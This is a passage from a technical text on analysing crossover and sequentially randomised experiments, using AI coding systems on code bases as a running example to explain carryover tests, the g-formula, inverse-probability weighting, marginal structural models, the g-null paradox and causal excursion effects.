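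A false equation can bias the estimates. If an analyst of the AB/BA example wrongly rules out carryover, the procedure estimates an immediate effect of 4 points in period 2, and the sandwich variance does not reveal the error. The procedure does not yet adjust for covariates, although covariate adjustment was the main source of precision in the heart safety trials. Jiang and Ding leave this extension for later work and note that carryover complicates it.

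They compared the procedure with a standard mixed model in simulated experiments on 100 units. The mixed model has period effects, a random effect for each unit and one coefficient for treatment, plus one for carryover when the simulation allows it. In the first set of simulations, the treatment effect was about −1 in period 1 and −0.5 in period 2.

| Simulated experiment | Mixed model: coverage of 95% intervals for treatment effects | Restricted least squares |
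|---|---|---|
| Four sequences, carryover, effect changes | 43–63% | 96–99% |
| Four sequences, no carryover, effect changes | 55–57% | 99% |
| Two sequences, no carryover, effect changes | 60–61% | 99% or more |
| Two sequences, no carryover, same effect in both periods | 99% | More than 99% |

The mixed model has poor coverage here because it has a single treatment coefficient, which Jiang and Ding compare with the effect in each period separately. Carryover is not the cause, since coverage is almost as poor without it, and the intervals for the carryover effect contained the true value at least 95% of the time. The two-sequence result without carryover is consistent with the theorem of Madsen and colleagues, which concerns the average effect over periods. An estimate near −0.75 is close to that average, even though it is far from the separate period effects of −1 and −0.5.

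In small experiments, confidence intervals from restricted least squares can cover the truth too rarely. In a second set of simulations, every unit had the same treatment effect, so the sandwich variance was no longer too large. With four groups of 25 units, coverage was only 92 to 94%, because 25 units are too few to estimate the weights well. Using equal weights or 500 units brought coverage back to about 95%.

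### Testing for carryover first

For many years, analysts commonly dealt with possible carryover by testing for it. If the test found no significant carryover, they pooled both periods; otherwise, they discarded period 2 and compared the groups in period 1 only. Shi and Ye trace this two-stage procedure to a 1965 paper by Grizzle.

The test adds up each unit's two outcomes. Every unit in an AB/BA experiment receives A once and B once, so the totals have the same mean in both sequences if there is no carryover and the effect is constant. In the example, they are 60 + 62 = 122 for AB and 40 + 66 = 106 for BA, and the difference of 16 is the carryover. In the bed-wetting trial, the totals differ by about 3.2 nights, more than the estimated drug effect of 2.04.

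The carryover test is noisy because it adds each unit's two outcomes, which doubles the unit's own level, whereas subtracting them would remove it. Suppose the AB/BA experiment has 50 code bases per sequence, and each code base's two outcomes have a correlation of 0.3. By a normal approximation, a test at the 10% level detects the carryover in only 27% of experiments. In the other 73%, the analyst pools and reports 12 points on average.

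Even when the test finds the carryover, the analyst is likely to report too large a difference, because the period 1 comparison in those experiments averages 29 points instead of the true 20. If the AB group happens to contain easy code bases, both A's lead in period 1 and the AB group's total rise, so the test tends to be significant when the period 1 comparison is too high. The two-stage procedure therefore reports an average of 12 points when the test misses the carryover and 29 when it finds it. Its 95% intervals contain the true value only about 76% of the time.

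Freeman published this criticism in 1989 and concluded that the procedure was too misleading to be of practical use. *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) reproduces the calculations. In one of Freeman's cases, a test of the treatment effect that should have a 5% false positive rate has a rate of 8.5% when there is no carryover, and just over 50% at the worst amount of carryover. Senn reports in *Viewpoint* that the procedure was still in use more than 30 years later.

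Liu and Zhang extend Freeman's results to non-normal outcomes and unequal group sizes. They prove that the carryover test has less power than a test of the treatment effect in period 1 alone if a unit's outcomes are not negatively correlated and the carryover is no larger than the treatment effect. An experiment large enough for a reliable carryover test therefore doesn't need the second period to detect the treatment effect. They also show that, without carryover, the two-stage intervals contain the true effect less often than they should exactly when pooling would improve precision.

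Their main illustration is a survey experiment in which 453 people rated their support for government spending on "welfare" and on "assistance to the poor", in random order. The experiment had 80% power to detect a treatment effect of 0.20 points on a three-point scale, but a carryover had to be at least 0.34 points to be detected with the same power. In calculations based on these data, the two-stage intervals contain the true effect 92.4% of the time without carryover and 43.3% of the time with a carryover of 0.19 points. A very large sample restores the coverage, but only because the test then almost always detects the carryover and the procedure discards period 2.

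Jiang and Ding offer a test that remains valid when the regression is wrong and works for any design with more information than unknowns. They applied it to a trial of a painkiller for menstrual pain with the sequences AAB, ABA and BAA, where the effects are not all identifiable unless the analyst assumes there is no carryover. The test of that assumption gave a p-value of 0.056. They then estimated the effects assuming no carryover, but such a borderline result only weakly supports the assumption, for the reasons Freeman gave.

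### When pooling remains valid

The pooled estimate can be unbiased even when the first treatment affects the next outcome. Liu and Zhang measure how much A and B each add to the next outcome and show that only the difference between the two averages, the carryover gap, matters. If working on a code base raises the score on the next task by 10 points whichever system did the work, the 10 points are part of the period effect and cancel. The pooled estimate is unbiased for a constant treatment effect when the carryover gap is zero. An evaluator can sometimes justify assuming a zero gap from knowledge of the systems, for example if both leave the same kind of record behind.

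A biased pooled estimate can still be the better way to detect that an effect exists. *Using the Maximum Test Statistic in the Two-Period Crossover Clinical Trial* cites a 1986 result by Willan and Pater. Pooling has more power than using period 1 alone if the carryover, as a fraction of the treatment effect, is below

2 − √(2(1 − ρ))

where ρ is the correlation between a unit's two outcomes. For ρ = 0.3 the limit is 0.82. In the code-base example the fraction is 16/20 = 0.80, so pooling is still slightly more powerful, although its estimate is 40% too low. Its standard error is 5.7 points, compared with 9.8 for period 1 alone.

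Shi and Ye reach an equivalent condition for their own estimand without assuming normal outcomes. They also require carryover to have the right sign. If it favours the better treatment, as in the example, pooling understates the effect, so a one-sided test gives no extra false positives. With the opposite sign the test is invalid, as in the case where A leaves problems for B and appears 8 points better even though the two systems are equally good.

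Liu and Zhang recommend that researchers give up the preliminary test and report how large the carryover gap would have to be to overturn the conclusion. If t is the pooled estimate divided by its standard error, a significant result stops being significant at the 5% level when the gap reaches

2 × (1 − 1.96/|t|) × pooled estimate

in the direction that exaggerates the effect. For t = 6, the gap must be 1.35 times the estimate. In the experiment with 50 code bases per sequence, a typical t is 12/5.7, or about 2.1. Then B would need to leave code bases only about 1.5 points better than A does for A's advantage to lose significance.

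Liu and Zhang examined eight papers with significant pooled results, mostly survey experiments. The estimated gap averaged 35% of the pooled estimate in absolute size, while the gap needed to overturn significance averaged 117%. Most of these effects therefore seem to have the right sign, although their estimated size may be wrong. In the code-base example, the gap is 133% of the pooled estimate, and A's advantage remains significant only because the gap works against A.

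## The g-formula and marginal structural models

In the four-sequence example, code bases do better in period 2 if system A worked on them in period 1. An evaluator can't tell why from the four success rates alone. If she suspects that A leaves useful notes, she can record whether notes exist and include this in the analysis. But the first assignment affects whether notes exist, so she has to average over them differently than over a baseline that no treatment has changed.

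The name "G-computation" is used for two kinds of averaging. Madsen and colleagues predict outcomes in one period and average them over the recorded covariates, which Vansteelandt and Keiding (2011), in *Invited commentary*, class as model-based standardisation. *Hypothetical Estimands in Clinical Trials* uses the name for Robins's formula for sequences of treatments. That formula, called the g-formula here, also averages over the contexts that earlier treatments produce.

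### Two steps for two periods

Suppose the carryover in the example works as follows:

| | Notes exist | No notes |
|---|---|---|
| How often, after A in period 1 | 80% | 20% |
| How often, after B in period 1 | 40% | 60% |
| Success of A in period 2 | 90% | 50% |
| Success of B in period 2 | 70% | 30% |

For a sequence with system a₁ first and a₂ second, the g-formula is

mean of Y₂(a₁a₂) = Σ P(context | a₁) × E(Y₂ | a₁, context, a₂)

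where the sum runs over the possible contexts. The first factor is how often a context arises after the first system, and the second is how well the second system then does in it. With notes as the context, this gives

- AA: 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82%
- AB: 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 30 = 62%
- BA: 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 50 = 66%
- BB: 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 30 = 46%

Always using A gives a success rate 36 percentage points higher than always using B. A's better performance on the current task, with or without notes, accounts for 20 of those points. The other 16 come from the notes. A leaves notes 40 percentage points more often than B does, and notes raise the success rate by 40 points (0.4 × 40 = 16).

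If independent coin tosses decide both assignments, the evaluator can estimate these four rates by averaging the outcomes in each sequence. If the second assignment depends on the context, the evaluator needs the formula, which requires that chance alone decides each assignment given the recorded history. The second assignment may depend on the first system and the notes, but not on an unrecorded trait that also affects the outcome.

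The formula also covers strategies that depend on the context. Suppose A is expensive, so a team starts with A and then uses B if notes exist and A if they don't. The success rate in period 2 is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50% = 66%. This is 4 points higher than under AB, and only a fifth of the second tasks need A. According to Richardson and Rotnitzky, the "g" stands for generalised treatment regimes, which include such strategies.

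### What a regression on the notes hides

An analyst might instead treat the notes as an ordinary covariate and fit

success in period 2 = α + Δ₁ (if A in period 1) + Δ₂ (if A in period 2) + c (if notes exist)

With enough data from all four sequences, the estimates approach α = 30, Δ₁ = 0, Δ₂ = 20 and c = 40, in percentage points. This model is correct, and 20 is the immediate effect. But if the analyst predicts each code base's outcome under AA and under BB while leaving its notes as recorded, the average difference is Δ₁ + Δ₂ = 20. This omits the 16 points that arise through the notes, because the comparison holds the notes fixed. The g-formula uses the same coefficients but lets the frequency of notes change with the first system, so it gives the correct 36 points.

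Holding the notes fixed can also create an effect where there is none. Suppose that half the code bases are tidy and half are messy, which nobody records. After A, notes exist in all tidy code bases and 60% of messy ones. After B, they exist in 60% of tidy ones and 20% of messy ones. Overall, notes are as common as before, but now they are useless. Both systems succeed on 80% of tidy code bases and 40% of messy ones, whatever happened in period 1. In period 2 the evaluator would see:

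| First system | Success if notes exist | Success without notes | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65% | 40% | 60% |
| B | 70% | 53% | 60% |

Among code bases with the same notes, those that began with A do worse, by 5 points if they have notes and 13 if they don't. This is because a code base without notes after A must be messy, while one without notes after B may well be tidy. This distortion is called collider bias, and it arises here because the first system and tidiness both affect whether a code base has notes. Friedberg, Mudd and colleagues (2025), in *Treatment Effect Learning Under Sequential Randomization*, warn of both problems in online experiments at Meta, where treatments in one session can affect later sessions. The g-formula avoids both problems and gives 0.8 × 65 + 0.2 × 40 = 60% after A and 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 53.3 = 60% after B.

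In this table, notes appear to raise success by 25 points after A and 17 after B, although they have no effect. Randomising the systems therefore identifies their effects, but not the effect of the notes. To attribute the 16 points in the original example to notes, the evaluator must also assume that no hidden trait affects both notes and success.

Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, describe the same difficulty in experiments with chatbots. They imagine randomly assigning people to a civil or an uncivil chatbot. Among the people assigned the uncivil chatbot, a therapist soon steers it back to politeness, while an internet troll escalates the exchange. Random assignment identifies the effect of being assigned the uncivil chatbot, but how much incivility people experience depends partly on who they are.

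*Linear mixed models with endogenous covariates* (Qian, Klasnja and Murphy, 2019) shows that including covariates affected by earlier treatments can also bias mixed models, even when the assignment probabilities never change.

### Inverse-probability weights

Weighting reaches the same averages without a model of the outcome. The analyst uses the notes only to work out how likely each code base was to receive the systems it did receive, and gives it the weight

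W = 1 / [P(a₁) × P(a₂ | a₁, context)]

If a coin toss decides each assignment, the weight is 1/(½ × ½) = 4 for every code base. Of 1,000 code bases, about 250 receive AA, and each represents four code bases. Because the weights are equal, the weighted average in each sequence equals the unweighted average.

Suppose instead that the first assignment is a coin toss, but that the evaluator then gives A to code bases with notes with probability 0.8 and to those without notes with probability 0.2. With 1,000 code bases, the expected numbers for AA and BB are:

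| Sequence | Notes | Code bases | Successes | Weight | Weighted code bases | Weighted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | yes | 320 | 288 | 2.5 | 800 | 720 |
| AA | no | 20 | 10 | 10 | 200 | 100 |
| BB | yes | 40 | 28 | 10 | 400 | 280 |
| BB | no | 240 | 72 | 2.5 | 600 | 180 |

The unweighted success rates are 88% for AA and 36% for BB. This gap of 52 points is too large because most of the code bases that stay on A have notes and most of those that stay on B do not. Weighting gives the correct rates of 82% and 46%, a gap of 36 points. It creates what Richardson and Rotnitzky call a pseudo-population, in which the second assignment no longer depends on the notes.

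In other data, the unweighted comparison can have the wrong sign. *Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures* (Shinozaki and Suzuki, 2020) constructs a cohort of 15,000 people in which exposure at both of two times lowers the risk of a bad outcome from 66% to 48%. The unadjusted risk is 51% among people exposed twice and 39% among those never exposed, so the exposure looks harmful. Adjusting for the intermediate variable as if it were a baseline variable gives 59% for both, so the exposure appears to have no effect. The g-formula and the weights both recover the correct risks of 66% and 48%.

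### Marginal structural models

With ten periods there are 1,024 possible sequences, and few units follow any one of them. A marginal structural model deals with this by assuming a pattern in the average potential outcomes. For the code bases it could be

mean of Y₂(a₁a₂) = β₀ + β₁ (if a₁ is A) + β₂ (if a₂ is A)

The values β₀ = 46, β₁ = 16 and β₂ = 20 reproduce all four success rates. The analyst estimates them with a weighted regression of outcomes on the two systems. Unlike the coefficient Δ₁ in the regression on the notes, β₁ includes the carryover, because the model averages over contexts instead of holding them fixed. For ten periods, the model might let the last outcome depend only on the current system and the number of earlier periods with A, which takes three coefficients.

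A marginal structural model can assume the wrong pattern of effects even if the weights are right. Shinozaki and Suzuki also fitted a model in which exposure has the same effect at both times. It gives the correct 18-point difference in risk between always and never exposed, but it estimates a risk of 57% for exposure at either time alone, when the true risks are 52% and 62%.

A marginal structural model can also hide an effect that depends on context. Suppose that, among code bases that began with A, a second period with A is 5 points better than one with B if notes exist and 20 points worse if they don't. If 80% of these code bases have notes, the average effect is zero, even though choosing the second system according to whether notes exist would help.

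Richardson and Rotnitzky warn that highly variable weights make the estimates unstable and biased in small samples. A common remedy is to multiply each weight by the overall probability of the unit's sequence. In the table above, AA has probability 0.34, so its weights of 2.5 and 10 become 0.85 and 3.4. Their ratio is unchanged, so the weighted rate is still 82%, but rare sequences now have less influence on a regression that combines several sequences.

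### What each method must get right

| Method | What must be correct |
|---|---|
| g-formula | How contexts arise, and how outcomes depend on context and systems |
| Weighting | The assignment probabilities |
| Doubly robust estimator | The outcome side or the assignment probabilities |

Any marginal structural model adds its own assumption about the pattern across sequences, and double robustness offers no protection if this pattern is wrong.

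Modelling how contexts arise is easy when the context is one yes/no variable, but much harder when it is a conversation history or a directory of files. An equivalent version of the g-formula avoids this step by averaging predictions in stages. To estimate the success rate under AA, the analyst first predicts every code base's outcome under A in period 2, which gives 90% with notes and 50% without, then averages these predictions over the code bases that began with A, which gives 82%. With more periods, the analyst regresses the predictions on the earlier history and repeats the process. This version needs no model of the full distribution of contexts, but the predictions must still be right.

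Weighting relies on the assignment probabilities instead. When Shinozaki and Suzuki estimated these probabilities with a model that left out an interaction, the estimated effect in their cohort changed from −18 to about −16 percentage points. In an experiment, the evaluator knows the probabilities.

A doubly robust estimator starts from predictions and corrects them with weighted residuals. For AA, it takes the 500 code bases that began with A, averages their predicted outcomes under A in period 2, and adds

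(1/500) × the sum of (outcome − prediction) / P(A in period 2 | context)

over those that did stay on A. In the weighting example, suppose the analyst predicts 70% for every code base, which is badly wrong. The residuals sum to 288 − 224 = 64 with notes and 10 − 14 = −4 without. The correction is (64/0.8 − 4/0.2)/500 = 0.12, and 70% plus 12 points is the correct 82%. If the analyst has the right predictions but wrongly uses a probability of 0.5 throughout, the residuals sum to zero in each context and the answer is again 82%. With both errors, the estimate is 94%.

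The augmented estimator of Madsen and colleagues works on the same principle within a single period.

### The g-null paradox

The g-formula can lead analysts to find an effect where none exists. *Estimation of Effects of Sequential Treatments by Reparameterizing Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Robins and Wasserman, 2013; first presented in 1997) illustrates this with a trial of the drug AZT in AIDS patients. Patients receive random doses d₁ and d₂ at two times, and the second dose may depend on the first and on whether the patient has become anaemic. AZT causes anaemia, but suppose it has no effect on viral load. A weak immune system, which nobody measures, causes both anaemia and a high viral load at the end of the trial.

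The analyst fits a linear regression of viral load on both doses and anaemia, and a logistic regression of anaemia on the first dose. The g-formula then gives an average viral load of

θ₀ + θ₁d₁ + θ₂ × P(anaemia | d₁) + θ₃d₂

Since AZT has no effect, this should be the same for all doses. But θ₂ is not zero, because anaemic patients tend to have weaker immune systems, and P(anaemia | d₁) rises with the dose along the S-shaped curve of a logistic regression. The linear term θ₁d₁ would have to cancel this curve at every dose, but a sloping line can meet such a curve at three points at most. In *Parameterizing and Simulating from Causal Models*, Evans and Didelez (2021) therefore find that cancellation is essentially impossible with four or more dose levels.

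At least one of the two regressions must therefore be wrong whenever the drug has no effect. Robins and Wasserman proved that a test based on them falsely detects an effect with probability approaching 1 as the trial grows. Adding a few interaction terms does not solve the problem.

McGrath, Young and Hernán (2021), in *Revisiting the g-null paradox*, measured the resulting bias by simulating 250 studies of 10,000 people in each of several settings. Treatment had no effect, and the average outcome was 500. The table gives the average error in the estimated effect, with the coverage of 95% intervals in brackets.

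| Models in the g-formula | Numerical dose, 1 follow-up time | Numerical dose, 10 times | Yes/no treatment, 1 time | Yes/no treatment, 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least flexible | 18.2 (1%) | 50.4 (0%) | 4.3 (54%) | 21.1 (0%) |
| Most flexible | 0.6 (98%) | −13.5 (73%) | 1.4 (86%) | −1.1 (94%) |

Flexible models removed most, but not all, of the bias. McGrath and colleagues cite two earlier simulation studies that found little harm, one of which used smaller samples. They also point out that the same conflict between models can arise when the treatment has an effect, so finding a plausible nonzero effect is no reason to ignore the conflict.

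Friedberg and colleagues try to guard against the paradox with flexible machine-learning models, fitted separately for each treatment. In all three of their simulated settings, these models had a lower mean squared error inside the g-formula than on their own. This supports using the g-formula when there is carryover, but it does not test whether flexible models guard against the paradox, because the comparison included no simpler models. McGrath and colleagues are more sceptical, noting that machine-learning predictions inserted directly into the g-formula can do worse than ordinary regressions, and that doubly robust methods make better use of them.

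Other remedies avoid the conflicting models. Robins and Wasserman describe a test that multiplies each patient's outcome by the difference between the assigned dose and its expected value under the randomisation. If treatment has no effect, these products average zero, regardless of how viral load and anaemia are related. Marginal structural models describe the effect directly, so setting the relevant coefficients to zero represents no effect. Evans and Didelez build a complete model of the data around a marginal structural model, and *Exact Simulation of Longitudinal Data from Marginal Structural Models* (2025) uses their approach to generate artificial data with a known effect.

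The paradox is less of a threat when a trial compares two systems and decides every assignment by coin toss. The following derivation does not come from these papers. If the analyst fits an ordinary linear or logistic regression with a term for each period's system, the residuals sum to zero among the code bases that began with A and among those that ended with B. If the analyst also takes the frequency of notes after each system directly from the data, then in large samples the g-formula's estimates for AA and AB average to the observed success rate among code bases that began with A, and its estimates for AB and BB average to the observed rate among those that ended with B.

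In the example, these observed rates are 72% and 54%. The gap between AA and BB is twice their difference, or 36 points, and the g-formula estimate must approach this value even if the regression is wrong. The argument does not apply to a numerical setting, such as a reasoning budget, that enters the regression as a straight line.

### Positivity in AB/BA experiments

All these methods need data on the sequences they compare, a requirement called positivity. Friedberg and colleagues state that at each step both treatments must have a probability above zero, whatever the earlier treatment and the current context. The router that sent every hard query to A violated this condition.

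An AB/BA experiment violates positivity by design. Once a code base has received A, the probability of receiving A again is zero, so the weight for AA, 1/(½ × 0), is undefined, and no code base receives that sequence. A marginal structural model does not solve this, because the period 2 data contain only the rates for AB and BA. Their difference, 66 − 62 = 4, estimates β₂ − β₁, and no analysis of these two rates can separate the 20 from the 16.

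The g-formula requires the same missing information, which is how well A performs in a code base where A has already worked. An AB/BA experiment does record how A performs with notes that B left (90%) and without notes (50%). If the evaluator assumes that notes are equally useful whoever wrote them and that nothing else carries over, these rates can stand in for the missing ones. Since A leaves notes 80% of the time, they give 82% for AA, and the same substitution gives 46% for BB. This calculation follows from the g-formula but does not come from a published analysis of crossover trials.

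The substitution fails if a hidden trait affects both notes and success. In the example with tidy and messy code bases, every sequence has a true success rate of 60%, but the substitution gives 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 53.3 = 67% for AA and 0.4 × 65 + 0.6 × 40 = 50% for BB. The evaluator would report a 17-point advantage for always using A when the two systems are equally good, and collecting more AB and BA data would not reveal the mistake.

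Letting some code bases keep the same system in both periods restores positivity. If a random 10% do so, an experiment on 1,000 code bases has about 50 in AA and 50 in BB. The standard error of the difference between these two groups is then 8.9 points, compared with 4.0 if a coin toss decides every assignment.

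## When a wrong model stays unbiased although behaviour depends on context

Outcomes depended on context in both the heart safety trials and the AB/BA experiment on code bases. A wrong regression caused no bias in the heart trials because no drug changed a later baseline. In the code experiment, the first coding system changed the context for the second, so the estimate ranged from 12 to 24 points, depending on the slope that the regression gave to the context. Even when assignments change the context, a wrong model can still give an unbiased estimate in large samples if the experimenter randomises again in every period.

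| Do earlier assignments change the context? | How the experimenter assigns systems | What a wrong working model can still estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No | In random order, such as AB or BA | The average effect over the contexts in the experiment |
| Yes | By a new random draw in each period | The immediate effect, averaged over the histories in the experiment |
| Yes | By a sequence in which the first system determines the second | Only the effect in period 1 |

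### Contexts that earlier assignments leave alone

Suppose some tasks have clear instructions and others have vague ones, and neither system influences which kind comes next. System A is 25 points better than B on clear tasks and 5 points worse on vague ones. If 60% of the tasks in the experiment are clear, A's average advantage is 0.6 × 25 − 0.4 × 5 = 13 points.

A linear mixed model with a single treatment coefficient leaves out the interaction between system and instructions. The model is wrong, but its estimate still approaches 13. The assignment in each period is unrelated to the kind of task, so the theorem of Madsen and colleagues applies, provided the design and the working covariance meet its conditions.

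The 13-point advantage applies to the experiment's mix of tasks. A company where only 20% of tasks are clear would see an advantage of 0.2 × 25 − 0.8 × 5 = 1 point. To predict this, the analyst needs a record of which tasks were clear, a separate estimate of the advantage for each kind of task, and the company's mix as weights.

Qian and colleagues call a covariate exogenous if, given its own past, it is independent of earlier treatments and outcomes. The weather is an example. The crossover theorem also allows covariates that are related to earlier outcomes, such as a volunteer's baseline QTc, as long as earlier treatments don't change them. The score from the previous period doesn't qualify, because it depends on which system worked in that period.

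### Randomising again in every period

Now suppose that the systems do change the context, as in the example where A leaves notes on 80% of code bases and B on 40%. If a new coin toss decides which system works in period 2, the notes are equally common on both sides of the comparison:

| Design | Notes exist where A works in period 2 | Notes exist where B works in period 2 |
|---|---|---|
| New coin toss in each period | 60% | 60% |
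| AB/BA | 40% | 80% |

With the coin toss, A succeeds on 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74% of code bases in period 2 and B on 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 30 = 54%. The difference is the correct immediate effect of 20 points. If a regression's slope for notes is badly wrong, the error shifts both estimates by the same amount, so the difference is still 20 points.

Mobile health researchers use this kind of design in micro-randomised trials, where a phone app decides at random, hundreds or thousands of times per person, whether to send a message such as a suggestion to go for a walk. Earlier messages may change a person's habits and mood, so the context at each decision depends on earlier assignments. Boruvka, Almirall and colleagues (2016) developed weighted and centred least squares for such data in *Assessing Time-Varying Causal Effect Moderation in Mobile Health*.

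"Centred" means that the analyst subtracts the assignment probability from the treatment indicator. Let X be 1 if A works in a period and 0 if B does, let p be the known probability of A, and let Y be the outcome. The working model is

Y = g(history) + β(X − p) + noise

where g is any combination of facts recorded before the assignment. Least squares chooses β so that the sum of

(X − p) × [Y − g(history) − β(X − p)]

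over all units and periods is zero. The errors in g drop out for the following reason. For a given history, X − p equals 1 − p with probability p, and −p with probability 1 − p, so its average is

p(1 − p) − (1 − p)p = 0

For a given history, g(history) is a fixed number, so (X − p) × g(history) also averages zero, however badly g predicts the outcome. Of the two remaining terms, (X − p)Y averages p(1 − p) times the difference between the mean outcomes under A and B for that history, and (X − p)² averages p(1 − p). If p is constant, β therefore approaches the average of this difference over all histories.

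The argument requires only that the current draw depend on the history solely through the known probability, so earlier assignments can affect the history. If p is constant and the model has an intercept, centring changes only the intercept, so ordinary least squares without centring gives the same β.

### Weights for changing probabilities

Centring is not enough when the probability of assigning A depends on the context. Suppose we change the example so that A is 30 points better than B if notes exist and 10 points better if they don't. With notes on 60% of code bases, the average effect in period 2 is 22 points. The experimenter assigns A with probability 0.5 if notes exist and 0.1 if they don't. The estimate from a regression on notes and system without an interaction approaches 26 points, because least squares gives more weight to contexts where both systems are common.

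Boruvka and colleagues correct this with the weight

W = p̃ / p if A works, and (1 − p̃) / (1 − p) if B works

where p̃ is a probability that the analyst chooses and also uses for centring. With p̃ = 0.5, code bases with notes have a weight of 1. Those without notes have a weight of 5 if A works on them and 0.56 if B does. The weighted data look as if a fair coin had decided every assignment, and the estimate approaches 22.

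To estimate a single average effect, the analyst must not let p̃ depend on the context. Setting p̃ equal to p would make every weight 1 and bring back the 26 points. If the analyst wants a separate effect for each context, p̃ may depend on that context.

Boruvka and colleagues tested the method on simulated trials with 30 people and 30 occasions each, repeated 1,000 times. The true average effect was −0.20. The first setting in the table has a strong moderator, a variable that both the treatment effect and the assignment probability depend on.

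| Setting | Analysis | Average estimate | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong moderator | Weighted and centred | −0.20 | 95% |
| | Ordinary regression, assuming no correlation | −0.10 | 78% |
| | Ordinary regression, assuming fading correlation | −0.10 | 57% |
| Moderator and delayed treatment effect | Weighted and centred, constant p̃ | −0.20 | 94% |
| | Weighted and centred, p̃ depends on the moderator | −0.14 | 89% |
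| Constant probability, delayed treatment effect | Centred, assuming no correlation | −0.20 | 96% |
| | Centred, assuming fading correlation | −0.13 | 66% |

In the last setting, the probability of treatment was always one half, so no weights were needed. The working model left out the previous treatment, even though that treatment affected both the outcome and a covariate. This omission didn't bias the estimate when the analysts treated a person's outcomes as uncorrelated. Assuming that the outcomes were correlated introduced bias, even though they really were correlated.

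### What the 20 points mean

The method estimates what researchers now call the causal excursion effect, which compares two brief departures, or excursions, from the experiment's assignment rule. In both scenarios, units receive randomly assigned treatments as usual until the current period, when every unit receives A in one scenario and B in the other. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) uses the same estimand.

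Lin and Qian (2026) point out in *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* that the excursion effect does not compare always giving a treatment with never giving it. In the original code-base example, the excursion effect is 20 points, while the difference between always using A and always using B is 36 points.

Boruvka and colleagues also define delayed effects, which the same method can estimate. A delayed effect is the difference between later outcomes after A and after B when the systems in between are assigned at random. Here the delayed effect of the first system is (82 + 62)/2 − (66 + 46)/2 = 16 points. Adding the immediate effect of 20 gives 36, the difference between AA and BB. With two periods and fair coin tosses, the two effects always add up to this difference, because the terms for AB and BA cancel. This identity is not in the paper. In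 longer experiments the sum is correct only if the effects of different periods are additive.

An analyst can also estimate separate effects for code bases with and without notes. Both effects are causal, even if a hidden trait such as tidiness affects which code bases have notes, because the systems are randomly assigned within each group.

*Estimating Time-Varying Causal Excursion Effect in Mobile Health with Binary Outcomes* (Qian, Yoo and colleagues, 2020) presents a version for pass/fail outcomes that estimates the ratio of success rates, here 74/54, or 1.37. Lin and Qian extended it to more than two treatments and proved that it also remains valid when the working model is wrong.

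### Why a mixed model can spoil the comparison

Suppose the evaluator tosses a coin for every code base in each period, then fits a linear mixed model with a period effect, one treatment coefficient and a random effect for each code base. The random effect biases the estimate here, although it does not in an AB/BA trial without carryover. The following derivation is not from the literature, but it uses the same equation as the proof of the crossover theorem.

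Let x₁ and x₂ be ½ in a period with A and −½ in a period with B, and let r₁ and r₂ be the residuals. Each code base contributes

x₁(c r₁ + d r₂) + x₂(d r₁ + c r₂)

to the equation for the treatment coefficient, where d/c = −ρ and ρ is the assumed correlation between a code base's two outcomes. The products x₁r₁ and x₂r₂ compare the systems within a period, as they should. The product x₂r₁ averages zero, because the second coin toss is unrelated to the first outcome. But x₁r₂ does not, because code bases that began with A do 16 points better in period 2. Solving the equation gives

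limit of the estimate = 20 − 8ρ

The bias is half the carryover times the correlation. With ρ = 0.5, the mixed model's estimate approaches 16 points. The random effect makes a good second outcome count as evidence of an easy code base, so the model attributes less of the success in period 1 to A, even though A's notes caused the good second outcome.

As ρ approaches 1, the estimate approaches 12, the same value as in the AB/BA experiment. A regression with a fixed level for each code base has the same limit. Bojinov, Rambachan and Shephard (2020), in *Panel Experiments and Dynamic Causal Effects*, proved that such fixed-effects regressions are biased for the immediate effect if treatments carry over and successive assignments are correlated. Subtracting each code base's average creates a correlation even when the coin tosses are independent. With two periods, a code base that is above its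 average use of A in one period must be below it in the other. Bojinov and colleagues propose an estimator that needs no outcome model and remains unbiased however long treatments carry over.

More periods help with one kind of working covariance but not with another. If carryover lasts for one period and ρ is 0.5, a random effect for each unit gives a limit of 19.5 points with 30 periods. If the analyst instead assumes that correlation fades, with a correlation of φ between neighbouring periods, the limit in a long experiment is

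20 − 16φ/(1 + φ²)

or 13.6 points for φ = 0.5. The same calculation explains the last simulation by Boruvka and colleagues. There φ was 0.71, and after adjustment for the covariate the previous treatment still changed the outcome by −0.14. The predicted limit is −0.20 + 0.14 × 0.47 = −0.13, which matches their result.

### The condition of Pepe and Anderson

Pepe and Anderson described the general problem in 1994. An analyst who regresses each outcome on the covariates of the same period can avoid bias in either of two ways. One is to use working independence, which means fitting the model as if a unit's outcomes were uncorrelated. The other is to make sure that covariates from other periods add nothing to the prediction:

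E(outcome | covariates of this period) = E(outcome | covariates of all periods)

*A Note on Marginal Linear Regression with Correlated Response Data* calls this an "important yet implicit assumption". The code-base example violates this assumption if the model omits notes, because the first system changes the expected second outcome by 16 points.

Adding the notes to the model can repair this if the first system affects the period 2 outcome only through them. But notes may be more likely after a successful first task. The notes in period 2 would then help predict the period 1 outcome, and the condition would fail again. This distorts the coefficient of the notes, which leaves some of the carryover in the residuals and biases the estimated treatment effect.

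Heart safety trials also violate the condition, since a volunteer's later baselines help predict earlier outcomes. In these trials, the working correlation can change the baseline slope, but the treatment estimate remains valid because the treatments are unrelated to all the baselines. The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary for an unbiased treatment estimate.

Tchetgen Tchetgen, Glymour and colleagues similarly warn that analysts who use weighting must still choose the working correlation carefully (*A cautionary note on specification of the correlation structure in inverse-probability-weighted estimation*).

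### Mixed models with endogenous covariates

Many researchers nevertheless want a mixed model because it can predict how each unit will respond. Qian and colleagues asked when a mixed model is safe to use in micro-randomised trials. Randomising the treatment is not enough, because the covariates can still depend on a unit's random effects. For example, a covariate that depends on earlier outcomes carries information about the unit's own level.

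This changes what the coefficients mean. Suppose a code base's score in each period is its own level plus noise, both with variance 1, and the previous score has no influence on the next. A mixed model with the previous score as a covariate describes a given code base, so the true coefficient of that score is zero. But among all code bases whose previous score was 10 points above the mean, the next score is on average 5 points above the mean, because high scores are more common in easy code bases. The two slopes would be equal if the covariates were exogenous.

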